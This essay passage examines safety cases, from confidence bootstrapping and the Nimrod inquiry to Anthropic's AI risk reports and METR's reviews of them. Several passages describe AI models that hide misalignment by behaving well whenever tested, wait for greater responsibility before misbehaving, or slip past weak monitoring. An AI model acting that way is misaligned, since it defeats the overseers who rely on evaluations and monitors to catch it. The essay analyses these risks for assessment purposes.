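Operators who can't prove in advance that a system is safe often start small. A robotaxi company, for example, begins with a few cars in quiet streets and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how much confidence this practice justifies. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises it, their "confidence bootstrapping" uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest chance that a system will operate safely for a limited period ahead. The operator keeps that period short at first and extends it as the record of safe operation grows.

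A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose an assessor has good reasons to give a system a 90% chance of having no dangerous faults, and knows nothing about how often it fails if it does have some. The system has handled n demands without a failure, and the operator wants to know about the next m. If a faulty system fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance of at least one failure in the next m is

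0.1(1 − p)ⁿ(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ)

Nobody knows p, so the assessor uses whichever value gives the worst answer. A very high p is not the worst, because the system would almost certainly have failed already. Nor is a very low one, because the system would probably get through the next m demands as well. The worst answer depends almost entirely on how large the next step is compared with the record so far:

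| Size of the next step | Worst-case chance of a failure during it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the record so far | 0.4% |
| Equal to the record so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times the record so far | 7.3% |

So an operator with 1,000 failure-free demands can take on 100 more with at most a 0.4% chance of a failure, and one with 10,000 can take on 1,000 more at the same maximum risk. Doubling the record carries a risk of up to 2.6% whether the operator does it in one step or eight, so small steps don't reduce the total chance of a failure. But they let the operator stop after the first failure, before it has deployed the system everywhere.

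The calculation depends on several conditions. Good reasons for the initial 90% must come from outside the record, for instance from the design. The system must stay the same, people must notice its failures, and the next demands must resemble the earlier ones. Everybody must also be able to survive the first failure.

Emergencies make nearly all of these conditions hard to meet. Waymo's cars had coped with smaller outages, but a city-wide blackout placed a different kind of demand on them. A plant that has an emergency every five years will have handled only two after a decade, so even a step equal to its whole record covers only two more emergencies. An AI system that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave most seriously violates the condition about similar demands, because each increase in its responsibilities may give it that opportunity.

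Safety can also decline without the record showing it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft that taxis with the help of machine learning. A safety barrier disengages the machine-learning system if the aircraft strays too far from its path. If the operators relax the barrier to let the aircraft stray further, the paper recommends that they keep counting failures by the original rule, because otherwise the statistics would no longer show the drift. In one of its examples, the updated risk estimate no longer meets the safety target, although nobody may have seen any harm.

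### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also reassure people without making them safer. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had escaped and reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

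Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. BAE Systems had left many hazards open or unclassified, and the ministry accepted the work anyway. According to Haddon-Cave, this happened because almost everybody involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

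Those 30 years of flying were real evidence, but only about flights on which fuel had not touched the hot pipe. The safety case was the best chance to notice this limit, but its writers used the flying record as a reason not to look very hard.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format itself encourages this. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and overlooking or explaining away evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they traditionally do when they analyse hazards.

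Defenders of safety cases have mostly accepted this danger and changed the method to reduce it. In eliminative argumentation, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the writers list reasons to doubt each step of the argument and gain confidence only by ruling them out. The people who look for doubts should not be the ones who want the system approved. A reviewer of the chemical plant's case would then get credit for finding the damaged sensors rather than for accepting the figure of 4,603 as reassuring.

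Independent challenge helps only if the challengers have time, access and the authority to delay a project. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, the defence company QinetiQ, failed to do its job properly. Challengers also cannot raise doubts that no one has thought of.

### Safety cases for AI

The UK AI Security Institute has done much of the early work on safety cases for advanced AI. Its researchers have written partial examples, which they call sketches and templates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* mentions two of these, an argument that a model can't do serious damage through cyberattacks and an argument that outside controls would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm.

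Buhl and colleagues took on the harder task of arguing that a system is honest. Their sketch relies on debate, a training method in which two copies of an AI system argue about an answer and a judge decides which of them has won. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, so that a system trained on this game learns to give true ones. The argument has four main claims:

- the system has become good at the debate game;
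- a system that is good at the game is mostly honest;
- it won't become much less honest while people are using it;
- people use it only where they can tolerate some errors.

The last claim restricts the stakes, and the sketch depends heavily on it. A "mostly honest" system may still lie occasionally, and Christiano's bound on the harm from those lies is useful only if no single decision matters much. The chemical company could let such a system suggest defeaters for its safety case, since engineers would have months to check the list. But the sketch wouldn't justify letting the system decide whether to close the valves.

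*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues more broadly that AI researchers have mostly presented safety cases as justifications a developer writes once the model is finished, whereas engineers in older industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism is fair, because a developer who finds a serious defeater in a finished product has a strong reason to explain it away. METR (2026), in its June progress report, favours assessing risk across a whole company at regular intervals over assessing each model once at release. This also suits arguments that expire, since a company may use its most capable models internally before any release.

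It's also unclear how a developer should express confidence in a safety case. In eliminative argumentation, a case with eight of its ten known doubts removed scores 8|10. This doesn't mean an 80% chance of safety, because one of the two remaining doubts may be fatal. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to put probabilities on the steps of an argument about cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, although working them out could improve the argument. The exercise is therefore worth doing, but its result shouldn't be published as a single percentage.

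### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has gone further than a sketch. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of its models' own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment.

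Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend and could do serious damage. The argument has eight main claims, several of which follow the routes described above. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which is an inability argument. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment, which is a containment argument.

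The report separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which could include emergencies. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from unknown severe misalignment of this kind is low, but the report lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", although each of its four lines of evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make it "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

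Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they can fail separately, but these seem to overlap. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones both depend on researchers recognising misalignment. If a misaligned model, current or earlier, behaved well whenever somebody checked, both reasons would fail. Anthropic warns that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

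In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with the conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In effect, they accepted the inability argument, which stops holding as models improve, and put much less weight on the arguments that would have to replace it.

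They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", partly because they weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a method gives a "low risk" result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. An assessor who initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high should lower that estimate only to about 16% after a "low risk" result. If the method gave that result only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same result would lower the estimate to below 3%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer can believe a conclusion and still find the evidence for it poor.

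The reviewers also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. A containment argument relies on somebody noticing an attempt in time, so weaker monitoring counts directly against Anthropic's safeguards. It also means that an outsider who read only the public version would have been too confident in them.

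Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they examined its argument without testing the models. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public could read METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

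In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This matters for the misalignment argument too, because if AI speeds up AI development, the limited abilities that made the July models fairly safe won't last as long.

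### What the outside auditors will do

Other companies will soon have outside reviewers as well. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny.

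The commitments are voluntary, though the White House is considering making them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

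So the companies are due to hire their auditors before they have settled the standards for the controls. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, keeps honest records and stops a release when it promised to. At the chemical plant, they could confirm that the 4,603 simulations took place and that nobody deleted a failure. But they can judge whether the simulations justify a claim about a real fire only if the company has written down its argument and lets them challenge it.

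Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly.

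She is probably right that certifying a vague claim is of little use. But a safety case with its defeaters written out is also a list of hypotheses to investigate, such as whether a model behaves differently when it sees a simulated fire. Publication is the larger obstacle. Under the terms METR worked on, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the public version, and an auditor hired by a company may have even less freedom to publish.
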